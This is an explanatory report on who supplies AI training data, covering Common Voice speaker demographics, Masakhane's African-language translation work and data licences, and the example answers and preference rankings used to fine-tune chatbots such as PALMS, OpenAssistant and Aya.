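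Speakers can choose to state their age, gender and accent. Until mid-2022 they could only choose an accent from a fixed list, but since then they have also been able to describe it in their own words. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, found 164 distinct accents in one English release, 148 of which speakers had written themselves. One speaker reported being "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" (RP is Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England). Such descriptions are more informative than "Indian English" but harder to use for measurement. The American Midwest was one of the most frequent regional answers, yet only 17 people mentioned it.

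African American English is not on the list, and Common Voice does not record race, so a developer cannot easily tell how much of its speech comes from the group that fared worst in the 2020 study. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* cites two tests of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's own speech recogniser, trained on the English recordings. DeepSpeech made more errors for speakers of Indian English than for speakers of American English, and also did worse on African American English.

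### Who contributes

The table breaks down the recordings in three languages by the speaker's stated gender and age. The English and Spanish figures come from datasheets for Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). The Pashto figures are for the previous release and come from *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026).

| Language | Male | Female | Gender not stated | Twenties and thirties | Sixty or older |
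|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3% | 17.8% | 38.9% | 38.7% | 5.2% |
| Spanish | 55.5% | 31.3% | 13.2% | 61.9% | 10.5% |
| Pashto | 0.3% | 57.8% | 42.0% | 79.2% | under 0.1% |

Recordings are split less evenly between men and women in French than in English. In the September 2025 release, 57% of French recordings came from men and 11% from women. Pashto appears to have more recordings from women than from men, but its labels may be misleading. When Jahani and colleagues listened to 300 of the unlabelled recordings, many sounded male to them.

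A few people can make a large share of a language's recordings, because Common Voice sets no limit on contributions and its leaderboards show how many recordings each user has made. Maison and Estève (2023) found in *Some voices are too common* that one person had made 7% of the French training recordings and ten people had made a quarter. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes almost everything. For Pashto it is 0.941, about the same as if 6% of the speakers had made all the recordings in equal amounts. Mbum has ten hours of speech from seven people, and Lau and colleagues found only one speaker each for Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole in a 2024 release.

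This concentration also distorts the figures for age and accent. In the Mozilla Common Voice datasheet for Spanish, 172 people in their sixties account for 10.4% of the recordings, an average of more than 1,000 each. Speakers with a Mexican accent supply 52.4% of the recordings and those with a Caribbean accent 1.3%, although the two groups are much closer in size (1,379 and 581 people). In *Too many recordings?*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum, a volunteer recalls that one man with a heavy accent contributed so much Turkish that models trained on the new release did worse than before.

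### Reading Wikipedia aloud

Volunteers mostly read sentences written by other people. Wikipedia supplied 92.9% of the English sentences and 98.4% of the Spanish ones. One English example is "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney." Reading this aloud records a speaker's pronunciation but none of the grammar or vocabulary of their dialect. The problem is more serious in Arabic, whose everyday dialects differ greatly from the formal written language. Lau and colleagues classified about three-quarters of the Arabic prompts as clearly formal and only about 1% as dialect.

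Many prompts are also very short. In 35 languages, half of the recordings last less than four seconds. Lau and colleagues warn that a model trained on isolated words and phrases may fail on longer speech, such as the soundtrack of a video. In Taiwanese Southern Min, 21 hours of audio contain only about 10 hours of speech because of pauses and silence.

Common Voice now also asks volunteers to answer questions in their own words. This newer collection is much smaller, with 62 datasets in the December 2025 release. Mozilla left the English answers out of that release because of quality problems.

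### Training on balanced voices

Maison and Estève tested whether a better mixture of speakers makes a speech recogniser fairer. They took a model pretrained on 7,739 hours of French audio and fine-tuned it on different selections from Common Voice, each with 50,000 recordings (about 71 hours). The table shows word error rates in per cent for four groups in the test set. "Native" means the accent of France, and "accented" means any other.

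| Training recordings | Speakers | Women | Men | Native | Accented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 5,275 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Women only | 598 | 16.9 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 |
| Men only | 598 | 17.7 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Native only | 432 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| Accented only | 432 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| Balanced by gender, age and accent | 1,079 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

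Training on the random sample gave better results for women than training on recordings of women alone. The balanced set had slightly lower error rates than the random sample for women and accented speakers, but the differences were not statistically significant. A model trained on 50,000 recordings from all 6,756 available speakers had an average error rate of 14.4% across the groups, compared with 14.8% for the random sample. Maison and Estève conclude that curators should seek as many speakers as possible before worrying about demographic balance.

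Their advice is sound for a project like Common Voice, but it understates how much it matters who the speakers are. The random sample had about nine times as many speakers as the women-only set and twelve times as many as the accented set. When the number of speakers was equal, training on speakers from the same group did help. Accented speakers had an error rate of 17.6% after training on accented speech and 19.5% after training on native speech, even though the accented set repeated some recordings. For women, the difference between the women-only and men-only sets was 0.8 points. The balanced set performed as well as the random sample with a fifth as many speakers.

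No selection of recordings came close to removing the gap between native and accented speakers. Maison and Estève suspect the cause is the pretraining audio, which contained almost no accented speech and came mostly from men. If they are right, later training on 71 hours of balanced recordings could not make up for what was missing from thousands of hours of pretraining.

The experiment also tested the volunteers' votes by training on recordings they had rejected. This gave an overall error rate of 16.7%, against 13.7% for the random sample of approved ones. Many of the rejected recordings must therefore be usable, and Maison and Estève suggest less strict rules.

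In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Whisper on training sets with different shares of female speakers. Fine-tuning shrank the performance gap between women and men by up to 97%, but a larger share of women did not consistently shrink it further. The smallest gap, 0.06 percentage points in women's favour, came from a training set with no women. Fine-tuning itself probably mattered more here than the balance of speakers.

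Neither study measures what Common Voice adds to a recogniser trained on other data. For many languages, there was little to compare Common Voice with. Ardila and colleagues believed their 2019 experiments gave the first published results for most of the languages they tested, at least with recognisers that learn directly from sound and text.

### Seeking out particular speakers

A project can also recruit the speakers it lacks. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., worked with Google to record about 600 hours of African American English in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and controls their licensing, and it planned to give researchers at historically Black colleges and universities access first. Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0, which lets anyone use them, so its contributors have no institution that can refuse a company on their behalf.

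Project Vaani, led by the Indian Institute of Science with support from Google, recruits people district by district across India. It asks them to describe pictures, so they choose their own words and often their own dialect. *VAANI* (2026) reports 158,441 speakers, of whom 52.8% are women, a much better gender balance than in Common Voice's English or French recordings. But 61.2% of the speakers are in their twenties, and most finished secondary school or university. People with little schooling are scarce, although they may have the most use for a device they can speak to.

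*AfriVoices-KE* (2026), which describes a collection of speech in five Kenyan languages, reports a similar pattern. Most of its 4,677 contributors spoke without a script, but 64% had studied beyond secondary school. Recruiting by place or language leaves other differences uncorrected, as does balancing faces by race.

### Voices that identify their speakers

Some groups may have good reasons to stay out of a public collection. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* examined six English speech technology datasets and found that transgender and non-binary people made up 0% to 1.4% of the speakers. It counted none among the 94,911 speakers in a 2025 release of Common Voice. The March 2026 datasheet lists 28 among 99,724, but the true number is unknown because 78% of speakers in that release did not state a gender.

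This makes it hard to find out whether recognisers fail these speakers. One earlier study tested several models and found they did worse on Common Voice speakers who had described their gender as "other", but there were only 8 to 86 such speakers per language. Meta removed non-binary participants from its Fair-Speech dataset because there were too few to give reliable results.

Recruiting more speakers would solve the measurement problem but could put those speakers at risk. A voice is harder to anonymise than text, and anyone who recognises the voice in a recording labelled "transgender" learns something that the speaker may have kept private. A large set of labelled voices could also help someone build software intended to detect a person's sexuality or gender identity. Researchers have already tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Once a recording is in the public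 domain, its speaker cannot control these uses.

The labels may also put people off. Common Voice offers "transgender" as an alternative to "male" and "female", so a transgender woman has to choose between two answers that may both be true.

Two small collections made by queer researchers have different access rules. The Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus has 14 speakers, and anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher and explain how they plan to use them. A set of 20 masculine voices is free to download but intended for clinical work, such as voice coaching for transgender men. Communities sometimes want their recordings made public, as when the people who recorded stuttered speech for StammerTalk pressed for its release.

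Sheppard and colleagues propose a framework that leaves such choices to the speakers. The community first decides whom the project should serve and who might be missing. Members then settle its purpose, the type of speech and the rules for access, and agree on who will record, annotate or organise. Finally, each person decides how others may use their voice and whether to withdraw it. Later decisions can reopen earlier ones. For instance, choosing a dialect may show that the wrong people are taking part. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the framework on a real dataset, and they based it on published work instead of new interviews with queer speakers. The framework also does not settle when the group must agree and when one member may decide alone. This question is difficult because one person's public recording can help others build a tool that affects everyone in the group.

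## Masakhane and language data made by African speakers

Common Voice volunteers supply and check recordings, but other people usually decide what to build with them. Masakhane ("we build together" in isiZulu), a network of researchers and speakers of African languages, opened every part of the work to its members, starting with machine translation. According to its first paper, *Masakhane* (2020), the network began in 2019 at Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school.

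Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, describe how little African-language text and how few African researchers there were to start with. Igbo, a Nigerian language with 27 million speakers, had 1,487 Wikipedia articles in May 2020, when English had 6.1 million. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had none. Authors at the five main language technology conferences of 2018 listed 2,695 affiliations, and only five were with African institutions.

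### Roles open to anyone

Nekoto and colleagues divide the work of building a translation system into five roles. Content creators write texts, translators translate them, curators choose what goes into the dataset, language technologists train the model, and evaluators judge its output. They call the people who will use the system or be affected by it stakeholders. For English and French, all these people have the tools they need, and better translation leads to more translated text, which improves the next system. For most African languages, some of these people are missing or have no contact with one another. A curator who cannot read Fon cannot tell whether Fon sentences are paired with the right translations, and a language technologist who knows no speakers has to rely on an automatic score to judge the system's output.

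Masakhane set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles. Someone who joined because they wanted school materials in their own language could follow a tutorial, train a model on Google's online computing service, and later advise on which texts to collect. Members voted on meeting agendas and chose which languages they worked on. The network falls towards the upper end of Delgado and colleagues' scale of participation because members helped set the questions as well as supplying data.

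Within about a year, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 translation systems, most of which translate from English into one of 39 African languages. Some members also created new text. A group of Nigerians translated their own stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member held sessions where Damara speakers collected and translated phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

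Nekoto and colleagues present Masakhane as an experiment on whether participation helps translation research, but they judge it by the number of people, languages and publications. Their results show that a volunteer network can build translation systems for dozens of neglected languages. Because they had no comparison group, such as a hired team with the same budget, the results don't show whether these systems are better than ones built another way.

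### Sentences from Jehovah's Witnesses

Masakhane's members chose the languages but mostly did not choose the text. Most of the systems were trained on JW300, a collection taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination that translates its publications for missionary work. JW300 covered more than 100 African languages and was the largest source of paired sentences for most of the languages Masakhane worked on. It contained biblical texts and lifestyle and opinion columns, so a model trained on it learned a language as one religious organisation writes it.

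Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a human one:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human translation, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The factor b lowers the score of translations that are too short. Suppose the human version is "The farmers sold their maize at the market" and the machine writes "beans" instead of "maize". Then 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 four-word sequences match, which gives a score of 50. In practice researchers add up the matches over a whole test set. BLEU penalizes errors heavily in languages such as isiZulu that build long words from many parts, because one wrong prefix makes the whole word count as wrong. A similar score, ChrF, reduces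 this problem by comparing sequences of characters.

To find out how the systems handled other subjects, 11 members corrected about 700 machine translations of text from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks. The table compares each system's BLEU score on JW300 sentences with its score against the corrected versions.

| Language | Training sentences | JW300 | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
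| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the JW300 score overstates quality for every language except Yoruba. Their figures support this for six of the nine languages, since Shona and Swahili also did at least as well on the new texts. But the scores based on corrected translations are generous, because an evaluator who starts from the machine's wording keeps whatever is acceptable, while an independent translator might phrase it differently. These scores also depend heavily on the evaluator. The Yoruba score of 85.9 means that one person changed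 very little in 39 sentences. Two people who corrected the same Hausa survey agreed only moderately on which translations were good (a rank correlation of 0.56).

Igbo did much worse than Yoruba on the survey despite having almost the same amount of training text. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to dialect. The Igbo training text and the model's output both mixed several dialects, but the evaluator had to settle on one.

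Masakhane eventually lost the use of the JW300 dataset. *Masakhane*, a case study of the dataset's legal status, reports that the Jehovah's Witnesses' website prohibited text and data mining, as a legal research centre in Nairobi established in a 2023 audit, and that the network asked for permission and was refused. Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, that the Luo and Luganda parts were unavailable.

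### News translated by native speakers

Adelani and colleagues, most of them Masakhane members, built a dataset from news instead. Native speakers of each language who also knew English or French collected articles from local newspapers on subjects such as politics, sport and education. Professional translators, also native speakers, then spent one to four months translating 5,000 to 8,000 sentences into each of 11 languages. The project paid everyone involved. It produced about 66,600 translated sentences, roughly half for training and the rest for tuning and testing. For five other languages, the researchers used existing news translations.

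They fine-tuned several pretrained models on these sentences. The best was a small version of M2M, the translation model compared earlier with BLOOM. The table shows its scores before and after fine-tuning when translating into seven languages it already covered. The Wikipedia test uses a variant of BLEU, so its scores are not comparable with those for news.

| Language | Training sentences | News, before | News, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
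|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setswana | 2,100 | 1.1 | 24.7 | – | – |
| Wolof | 3,360 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Hausa | 3,098 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| isiZulu | 3,500 | 5.6 | 21.0 | 3.3 | 19.2 |
| Yoruba | 6,644 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 13.4 |
| Igbo | 6,998 | 2.8 | 24.7 | 2.8 | 19.9 |
| Swahili | 30,782 | 20.1 | 26.7 | 20.9 | 27.1 |

Of these, only Setswana and Wolof had newly translated training sentences. The method also worked for some languages that were new to M2M. Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali, reached 22.7 with 3,302 sentences. Mossi, from Burkina Faso, reached only 1.0 with 2,287 sentences. Nine of the 16 languages stayed below 15. A few thousand sentences can turn a useless system into a rough but working one, though not in every language.

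Most of the gains carried over to the Wikipedia scores, a useful outside check, but the Hausa gain nearly vanished. The Hausa training sentences came from an existing collection called Khamenei, which seems to be text from the website of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader. If so, "news" described it loosely, and one kind of religious and political writing had replaced another.

The subject of the new sentences mattered, not just their number. Mixing the religious text with the news gave the model many times more training data but left the average score about the same (15.2, against 15.4 for news alone). Training on the mixture and then finishing on news raised it to 16.7. As in the image experiments, the data the model saw last had a large influence. The religious text still had some value. Setswana, with 870,000 religious sentences, rose from 24.7 to 31.9, so giving up JW300 was a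 real loss for its speakers.

Models trained on religious text alone translated news poorly, and some of their mistakes reflected that training text. One model translated a Luganda phrase meaning "the world's first full novel" as "a full scroll of the first in all the earth". Another, translating from Bambara into French, turned the three pillars of a political transition into three grasshoppers. Training on news sentences corrected both errors.

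The experiment did not test whether Masakhane's role in running the project mattered. A translation agency that hired equally good native speakers might have achieved the same scores. Adelani and colleagues argue that people who know a community can better judge whether text is appropriate and relevant to it. BLEU cannot measure appropriateness or relevance.

### Speakers who are still missing

The translators had to read English or French because the articles were in those languages. The project aimed partly to bring news to people who know only African languages, but those people could not translate the sentences or check them against the originals. The choice of articles also depended on what newspapers had printed in English and French. Masakhane meets online, mainly through chat and video calls, and most of the 37 members who answered its 2020 survey were undergraduates.

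Smaller languages and regional varieties are missing as well. Each of the 16 languages in the news dataset has at least a million speakers, while Africa has more than 2,000 living languages. A dataset with one translation per sentence includes only one way of writing it. Masakhane's evaluators found news websites helpful for settling questions of spelling and terminology, but relying on them probably favours the written standard over what people say at home.

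Nekoto and colleagues reply that the network removes the barriers it can. It requires no qualifications, offers tutorials and mentors, and shares meeting notes so that people with little time can keep up. Evaluators often asked family and friends about difficult sentences, which involved people who would never have joined the network. These measures bring in many people without research training but do less for those without an internet connection. Nekoto and colleagues also acknowledge that a translation system is of no use to people without electricity.

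*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), which extends the news dataset to 21 languages, reports that differences in resources and standardisation still affect how well the models perform in each language. It also warns that the translations are so fluent that errors in grammar and logic are easy to miss. Missed errors are most dangerous for readers who cannot check the original. The models probably carry the biases of the larger models they were built on, but neither study tested them for stereotypes.

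### Why open data can favour outsiders

The Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse Masakhane because they controlled their text. Speakers who release a dataset under an ordinary open licence give up the power to refuse. Tarkowski (2026) argues in *NOODL* that identical terms for everyone favour whoever has the most computing power and money. A multinational company can download the same recordings as a researcher in Nairobi, combine them with its other data and start selling a product before the researcher has found a grant, which leaves local firms with no market. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most widely used open licences, acknowledged in February 2026 that its licences cannot prevent such reuse and that funders often require them.

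Withholding data also prevents other researchers from using it. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that translated more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, but could not release them because no suitable African licence existed that would benefit the contributors.

The Esethu Framework, led by the South African company Lelapa AI, tries to avoid both outcomes. Anyone may use an Esethu dataset for research. Companies need a commercial licence, which is free for African firms. Other firms pay a fee, which must fund more data in African languages. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in Africa, or if its largest shareholding is African.

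Rajab and colleagues tried the framework on ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight paid speakers, who read aloud from a government magazine. Fine-tuning a speech recogniser on the recordings lowered its word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test covered 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The experiment shows that the recordings are useful, but it did not test whether the licence works.

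The only evidence for the licence itself is a projection, which does not seem to add up. Rajab and colleagues estimate that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours within a year. They assume a monthly income that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. Over 12 months this comes to about 16% of the original cost, enough for 1.6 more hours at the original price. Recording would have to become enormously cheaper, or the projection must include income they do not mention.

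### A licence with two sets of terms

Esethu drew on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which Okorie and Omino (2025) set out in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. Users in Africa and in other countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income may use a NOODL dataset, including commercially, if they credit its makers and share what they build from it on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owners specify, such as money, access to computers, training or a share in the research.

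Researchers at Maseno University in Kenya adopted the licence in 2025 for recordings of Dholuo, the language listed as Luo above. Contributors helped design the data-sharing rules in workshops and chose NOODL themselves, which makes this one of the more participatory datasets in its governance. As of April 2026, Tarkowski knew of no other dataset that used the licence. He is unsure how a community would detect a violation or act on one. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned his report and other Mozilla projects supported the licence's development, so his doubts are more credible than his praise.

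People also disagree about which users should have to offer something in return for the data. China is not a high-income country under the licence, so a large Chinese AI company has no such obligation, but a small Portuguese university does. Lelapa AI preferred to separate Africa from everywhere else, and Esethu does so. Supporters of open data object that any such condition restricts a shared resource. Omino answers that communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

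Developers need to combine datasets, but the licences often conflict. In *Open but Incompatible*, van Gassen (2026) checked more than 20 families of African-language text and speech collections. Datasets under two common Creative Commons licences cannot be published as a single collection, because one licence requires adaptations to carry the same licence and the other forbids commercial use. A third type forbids adaptation, including splitting the text into tokens or adding labels. Some datasets came with contradictory statements of their terms. New licences with different rules for different countries will add to the work of checking compatibility, and the smallest teams are the least able to afford a lawyer.

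### Promises to 3.4 billion speakers

In July 2026 the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet, published a framework for a "minimum viable dataset", meaning what a language needs to be included in AI. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* summarises one of its findings as "Translation is not representation." A model can translate English sentences into Luganda without learning anything that Luganda speakers know or care about. CODI therefore asks for cultural content and community control as well as enough data to train a model. It wants communities to assess what their language already has and then set their own goals, from making it searchable online to building a chatbot.

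By this standard, Masakhane's news dataset is only a start, because all its sentences began as English or French text. The Damara sessions come closer, although they produced far less text. CODI has not shown that a dataset built to its framework makes a better model. It plans to turn the framework into a toolkit for communities.

Two months later, on September 21, a much larger group of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, Lelapa AI and CODI, adopted a shared five-year goal. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) describes the goal as enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI "in their own language and voice". The foundation had already helped pay for African Next Voices, a collection of 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages,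 according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026).

The coalition wants better data partly because translation errors can harm people. Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) gives an example from a foundation report. If a pregnant Malawian woman says her waters have broken, a model might translate this as "thrown away water", and a nurse relying on the translation could miss that she is in labour.

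The Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises to collect data with consent, publish benchmarks and build tools that any developer can use. It sets no minimum accuracy that a tool must reach before its speakers count towards the 3.4 billion, and it does not specify how much each member will contribute. The goal means little until the members agree on a standard, because a system that scores only 1.0 in Mossi is still technically available in Mossi.

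The statement also promises both non-proprietary data "open to every builder" and value that flows back to communities through local ownership, two aims that Esethu and NOODL treat as conflicting. If "every builder" includes Google and OpenAI on the same terms as a start-up in Kampala, the coalition will offer the kind of openness that the African licences were written to limit. Lelapa AI, which helped create one of those licences, has signed the statement. The members have given themselves a year to work out the coalition's structure and governance, and they have not yet said whether a community that contributes data will be able to charge for it or refuse a particular use.

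## Example answers and preferences that shape chatbots

Masakhane's members supplied text from which models could learn their languages, but people's writing can also teach a model how to behave. After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. To turn it into a chatbot, developers first fine-tune it on example answers written by people. They then ask people to choose between several answers to the same question, and train the model to produce the kind they chose. Both steps use very little data compared with pretraining, so a small group can have a large effect on a chatbot's manner and opinions.

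### Eighty answers for GPT-3

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI changed GPT-3's answers on sensitive subjects with only 80 examples. They picked eight categories and wrote the position the model should take on each. On human characteristics, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. On health, it should not diagnose anyone or present alternative medicine as a scientific treatment.

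The researchers then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad topics such as history and government policy ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"), and ten targeted sensitive categories in which GPT-3 had done badly. A professional writer drafted answers of 40 to 340 words, following the researchers' outlines for the ten sensitive questions. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the resulting model wrote worse and seemed more biased.

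Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on the 80 answers and asked them 40 new questions. Three hired evaluators rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The table shows the average ratings for the largest model.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
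| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |

Toxicity scores fell too, and general ability hardly changed. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled one in the training set, so the model was not just repeating its training examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the 80 answers steered it towards pretraining text that expressed similar views.

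The researchers also fine-tuned a comparison model on 100 passages from books and encyclopedia articles. Its toxicity fell less, so good prose alone does not explain the result. But those passages did not answer questions, so some of the gain in ratings may come from learning to answer in a calm, informative way, whatever position the answers took.

The ratings measure agreement with OpenAI's positions, so a highly rated answer is not necessarily a good one. When the fine-tuned model was asked whether terrorism can be justified, its answer was no, followed by the claim that soldiers may sometimes kill civilians for "a greater good".

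Results on stereotypes were mixed. The researchers had each model describe various groups and recorded only the most common descriptive word for each, which is weak evidence that bias rose or fell. In the largest model, the word for white people changed from "Supremacist" to "Canadians". The word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which Solaiman and Dennison count as a new bias, and the smallest fine-tuned model still produced "Terrorism".

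Solaiman and Dennison are open about whose values these were. They based the positions on US law and international human rights law, the lens they "felt able to model", and they acknowledge that powerful institutions largely write US law. Of the evaluators, 74% were white and none was over 54. The method could support almost any other position, but if it works by drawing out text from pretraining, it may fail for cultures that the pretraining data barely cover. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), an outside study of GPT-3's values, welcomes the human involvement but notes that it takes a lot of labour, time and money.

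### Conversations written by volunteers

OpenAssistant let anyone help write example conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Some volunteers wrote opening questions, which were chosen by lottery for others to continue. Others replied as the assistant or wrote the user's next message. Reviewers flagged spam and abuse, rated messages for qualities such as helpfulness and politeness, and ranked competing replies.

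Several people ranked each set of replies, and a voting rule merged their rankings. The rule compares every pair of replies and settles the pairs with the largest majorities first. Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put C last and two prefer A to B, so the merged ranking is A, B, C, which doesn't show that one person preferred B to A.

OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to put accuracy and helpfulness first and not to rank replies by personal belief. An assistant asked for its opinion had to present at least two common viewpoints. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, or exercising authority of their own. It argues that a project's instructions and its way of combining answers should fit the same role. OpenAssistant's did not quite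 do so, because the project counted rankings as votes but asked volunteers to apply the organisers' standards.

The 89.1% male share that Ziems and colleagues cite and a median age of 26 both appear to come from a survey announced on the project's Discord chat server. About 2% of the volunteers (270 people) answered, and about 95% of them were glad they had taken part in the project. Active Discord users were the most likely to see the survey, so the true share of men could be higher or lower, though a result this lopsided makes an even split very unlikely. A small number of heavy contributors wrote much of the dataset, so even an accurate count of volunteers would not show whose views it mainly contains.

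Kilcher and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on the conversations consistently beat the models they started from. In their table, Falcon's average on a group of standard tests rose from 72.3 to 74.0, but Pythia's stayed at 60.3. Further training on the volunteers' rankings did not reliably help, perhaps because the volunteers had ranked one another's replies rather than the model's. In a preliminary test, a model trained on the conversations had more balanced political leanings than ChatGPT, but Kilcher and colleagues warn against relying on this result.

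### Aya and its uneven workforce

OpenAssistant's messages were mostly in English and Spanish. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the company Cohere, set out to collect example answers in many more languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 204,114 questions and answers in 65 languages, from a project with 2,997 registered users in 119 countries.

Contributors could write a new example, edit an existing one, or rate other people's work. About two-thirds of the examples were new, and some of the edited ones had been machine-translated. The instructions encouraged contributors to choose subjects from their own culture and region, so an Igbo speaker asked how the Igbo celebrate the new yam festival, and a Persian speaker asked how many nests there are in the pigeon tower at Meybod. A dataset translated from English would be unlikely to contain either question.

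Contributors earned points on a leaderboard, and halfway through the project the organisers added a quality score based on reviews by other contributors. They also urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers became noticeably longer. A model trained on these answers will probably learn to write at length, which reflects the organisers' preferences as much as the speakers'.

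The work was divided very unevenly among languages and contributors. The number of examples ranges from 14,597 in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. One person wrote or edited everything in Zulu, and another did so in Sindhi. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the examples. Of the registered users, 68.1% were men and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. One contributor misunderstood the format and submitted 3,684 items in three languages that used a passage as the question and its continuation as the answer. In a language with only a few annotators, a mistake like that could affect most of the data.

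In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) used the examples to help fine-tune Aya, a model with 13 billion parameters, in 101 languages. They compared it with mT0x, which started from the same pretrained model but was fine-tuned on an older collection. Professional annotators in seven languages preferred Aya's answers about three-quarters of the time. On multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, Aya scored 37.3% and mT0x scored 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%.

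The improvement varied by language. Aya's accuracy on these questions rose from 32.2% to 39.7% in Spanish and from 27.9% to 32.1% in Telugu, so the gap between them widened. In translation, the languages with the least data had the largest percentage gains.

Most of this improvement cannot be credited to the volunteers, whose examples made up 10% of the final training mixture even after the developers repeated each one about 12 times. Machine-translated datasets made up 47.5%. Another 22.5% consisted of answers written in English by Command, Cohere's commercial model, and then translated by machine. Aya seems to have learned some of its behavior from Command's answers, because when it refused a harmful request it often identified itself, in the user's language, as a model trained by Cohere.

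Üstün and colleagues also tried a mixture in which the volunteers' examples made up 25% of the data, and it generally did worst of the three they tested. They attribute this to the dataset's small size rather than its quality, since the model saw each example more than 30 times. When they added one source at a time, the volunteers' examples did improve open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4.

### Giving people a real choice

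Example answers show a model what to write, and preference data record which answers people like. But people can only choose from the answers on offer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether those answers differ enough. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, each with four possible answers.

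Zhang and colleagues had prepared three of the four answers to express different values, using two scales from research on world values. One runs from religion and tradition to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Participants' choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis excludes every case in which a participant preferred the fourth answer, an ordinary one from Meta's Llama model. This exclusion may make the mismatch look larger than it is.

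Developers usually produce the answers people choose between by running a model several times with some randomness. Each run is independent, so rare kinds of answer seldom appear. If a model gives a religious answer 4% of the time, the chance that at least one of four answers is religious is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. This happens to be the average share of sets in which Zhang and colleagues found an answer with traditional values. In the other 85%, a religious person has no suitable answer to choose, so their choice shows only which secular answer they dislike least.

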